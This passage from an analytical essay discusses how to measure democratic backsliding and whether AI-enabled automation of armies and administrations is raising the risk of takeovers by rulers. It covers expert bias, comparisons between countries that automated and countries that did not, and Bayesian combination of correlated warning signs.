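Freedom House replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that its ratings cover civil liberties as well as elections and show a gradual decline over 17 years. Most of its analysts also live outside the United States, which makes it harder to attribute the decline to the mood among American academics. Other critics pointed to gaps in the objective data and argued that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024)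 looked for the suspected bias in repeated surveys of experts on American democracy and did not find it. For instance, experts who had rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others. This test was indirect, since comparing experts with one another would not reveal a bias they all shared.

Little and Meng (2024) say in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that everyone in the debate agrees that some countries are backsliding. The dispute is about the worldwide average. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) distinguishes three aspects of objectivity and says that part of the dispute is about the word "objective". Counting election results removes the expert's judgment about each country, but somebody still has to judge that election results are the right thing to count.

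AI could make both of Little and Meng's explanations more relevant. Alarming news about AI might bias the experts. A leader with good surveillance and a loyal administration might also win elections by normal margins, leave the constitution unchanged and have no need to attack journalists. The objective measures would then stay level during a real takeover.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, offers a partial remedy for bias in expert ratings. It uses observable facts to predict the scores experts would give, so the resulting ratings do not depend on the experts' current mood. A forecaster could estimate the relation between facts and scores from the years before 2020, apply it to later years, and compare the predicted scores with the experts' actual ones. A gap that opened in every country at once would suggest bias, while a gap in only a few countries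 might mean that their leaders had found methods the observable facts don't capture. Records of individual events are then the best way to check. An evidence brief by Democratic Erosion (2024), a research consortium, recommends expert and objective measures for following trends across countries, and event data for studying how erosion and resistance to it happen.

### Attributing a break to AI

Even a real change in the hazard might have nothing to do with AI. Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Reply to Fiscella*, note that erosion by elected leaders became distinctly more common over the past 25 years, whereas earlier threats to democracy tended to be military coups, so the rise began when AI could do very little. In their own research, they link the rise to income inequality, and other scholars attribute it to polarization or the growing influence of China and Russia. If takeovers keep increasing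 in the 2030s, the simplest explanation will be that the same causes have persisted.

Comparing countries by their exposure to AI helps to separate these causes. Suppose 20 democracies automate much of their armies and administrations and 20 similar ones do not. Over the next five years, the average democracy score falls by 0.06 in the first group and by 0.02 in the second. The second group's fall is an estimate of what would have happened in the first group without automation, so AI's apparent effect is 0.04. But if the first group's scores were already falling faster, by 0.03 against 0.01 over the five years before automation, then 0.02 of the apparent effect continues that earlier difference and only the other 0.02 is new.

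This design removes anything that affects both groups equally, including a worldwide change in experts' standards. It does not remove experts' bias against countries they know have automated, or deal with rulers who automate *because* they plan to stay in power. In the latter case, automation is a symptom of the danger as well as a possible cause. The best protection is to find countries that automated early for some unrelated reason, much as the study of African phone coverage used lightning. For example, the foreign company that had supplied a country's army for decades might have switched to autonomous systems before its competitors did.

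If AI is raising the hazard, the rise in each country should also follow that country's own deployment of AI, whereas a geopolitical shock affects many countries in the same year. If one country automates in 2029 and another in 2034, the hazard should rise about five years later in the second. A rise in both in 2029 would suggest another cause, unless plotters or rulers in the second country acted early because they expected automation.

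Another check uses outcomes that AI should not affect. One is coups in countries whose armies are not automated. If these increase as much as coups in countries with automated armies, the cause is probably something else. Another is experts' ratings of years before automation, since AI cannot have damaged a country's democracy in 1995. If the 1995 scores of countries with automated armies fell in later editions of V-Dem's data while those of other countries did not, the experts' opinions would have changed, and that change could also explain part of the fall in the recent scores.

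Inequality needs more care than other rival causes because AI might increase it. If AI made a few people much richer and the resulting anger brought an authoritarian to office, AI would have contributed to the breakdown through inequality rather than through obedient machines. Holding inequality constant removes this effect from the estimate, which is appropriate when studying the danger of automated armies but not when studying AI's total effect on democracy.

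Forecasters also need to say in advance which sign they will use, for which countries, by what date, and what reading would change their minds. If they test 20 independent signs, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and they will usually be able to find a plausible explanation for it that involves AI.

### Combining the signs

A forecaster can combine weak signs with Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 5% probability that a break has already begun somewhere. Capability growth has sped up, and the forecaster gives that a 90% probability if a break has begun and 60% if not, a ratio of 1.5. No army is known to have sharply reduced the number of people it needs, and the forecaster gives that a 40% probability if a break has begun and 98% if not, a ratio of 0.41. Multiplying the prior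 odds by both ratios lowers the probability of a break from 5% to 3%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how the absence of a sign from the middle of the chain can outweigh the presence of a striking one from the beginning.

Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios is correct only if the signs are independent once we know whether there has been a break, and often they are not. Suppose that in 2030 the prior probability of a break is 10%, and three signs appear together: V-Dem's scores for automated countries fall, Freedom House's scores for them fall, and a survey finds that political scientists are more worried about them. Each sign has a 60% chance of appearing if there has been a break and a 20% chance if there has not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which raises the probability of a break to 75%.

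But all three signs come from people who read the same news and may be the same people. Suppose there is some chance that the signs reflect a single shared opinion and so appear together or not at all, and that otherwise they are independent.

| Chance that all three reflect one shared opinion | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 75% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 51% |
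| 50% | 3.9 | 30% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

A 10% chance that all three signs reflect one shared opinion reduces the combined ratio by about two-thirds. Without a break, three independent signs would all be false only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so their agreement would be strong evidence. A single shared opinion, also without a break, would be wrong 20% of the time, so a 10% chance of one produces three false signs in 2% of cases by itself.

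The capability evidence has the same weakness because its three parts overlap. The AI Futures Project's shorter timelines rely heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and that estimate draws on tests of some of the same models as the break in Epoch's index. Together, the three deserve little more weight than the best of them would get alone.

Signs from different steps of the chain are less likely to share errors, but they can still be redundant. If auditors establish that a president can command an automated army with the help of five people, news that AI has become more capable or that the army has bought more machines adds almost nothing to the case that the president no longer needs soldiers, because both mattered only as clues to that fact. A forecaster who can afford only one new dataset should probably choose a count of the people who can still refuse orders.
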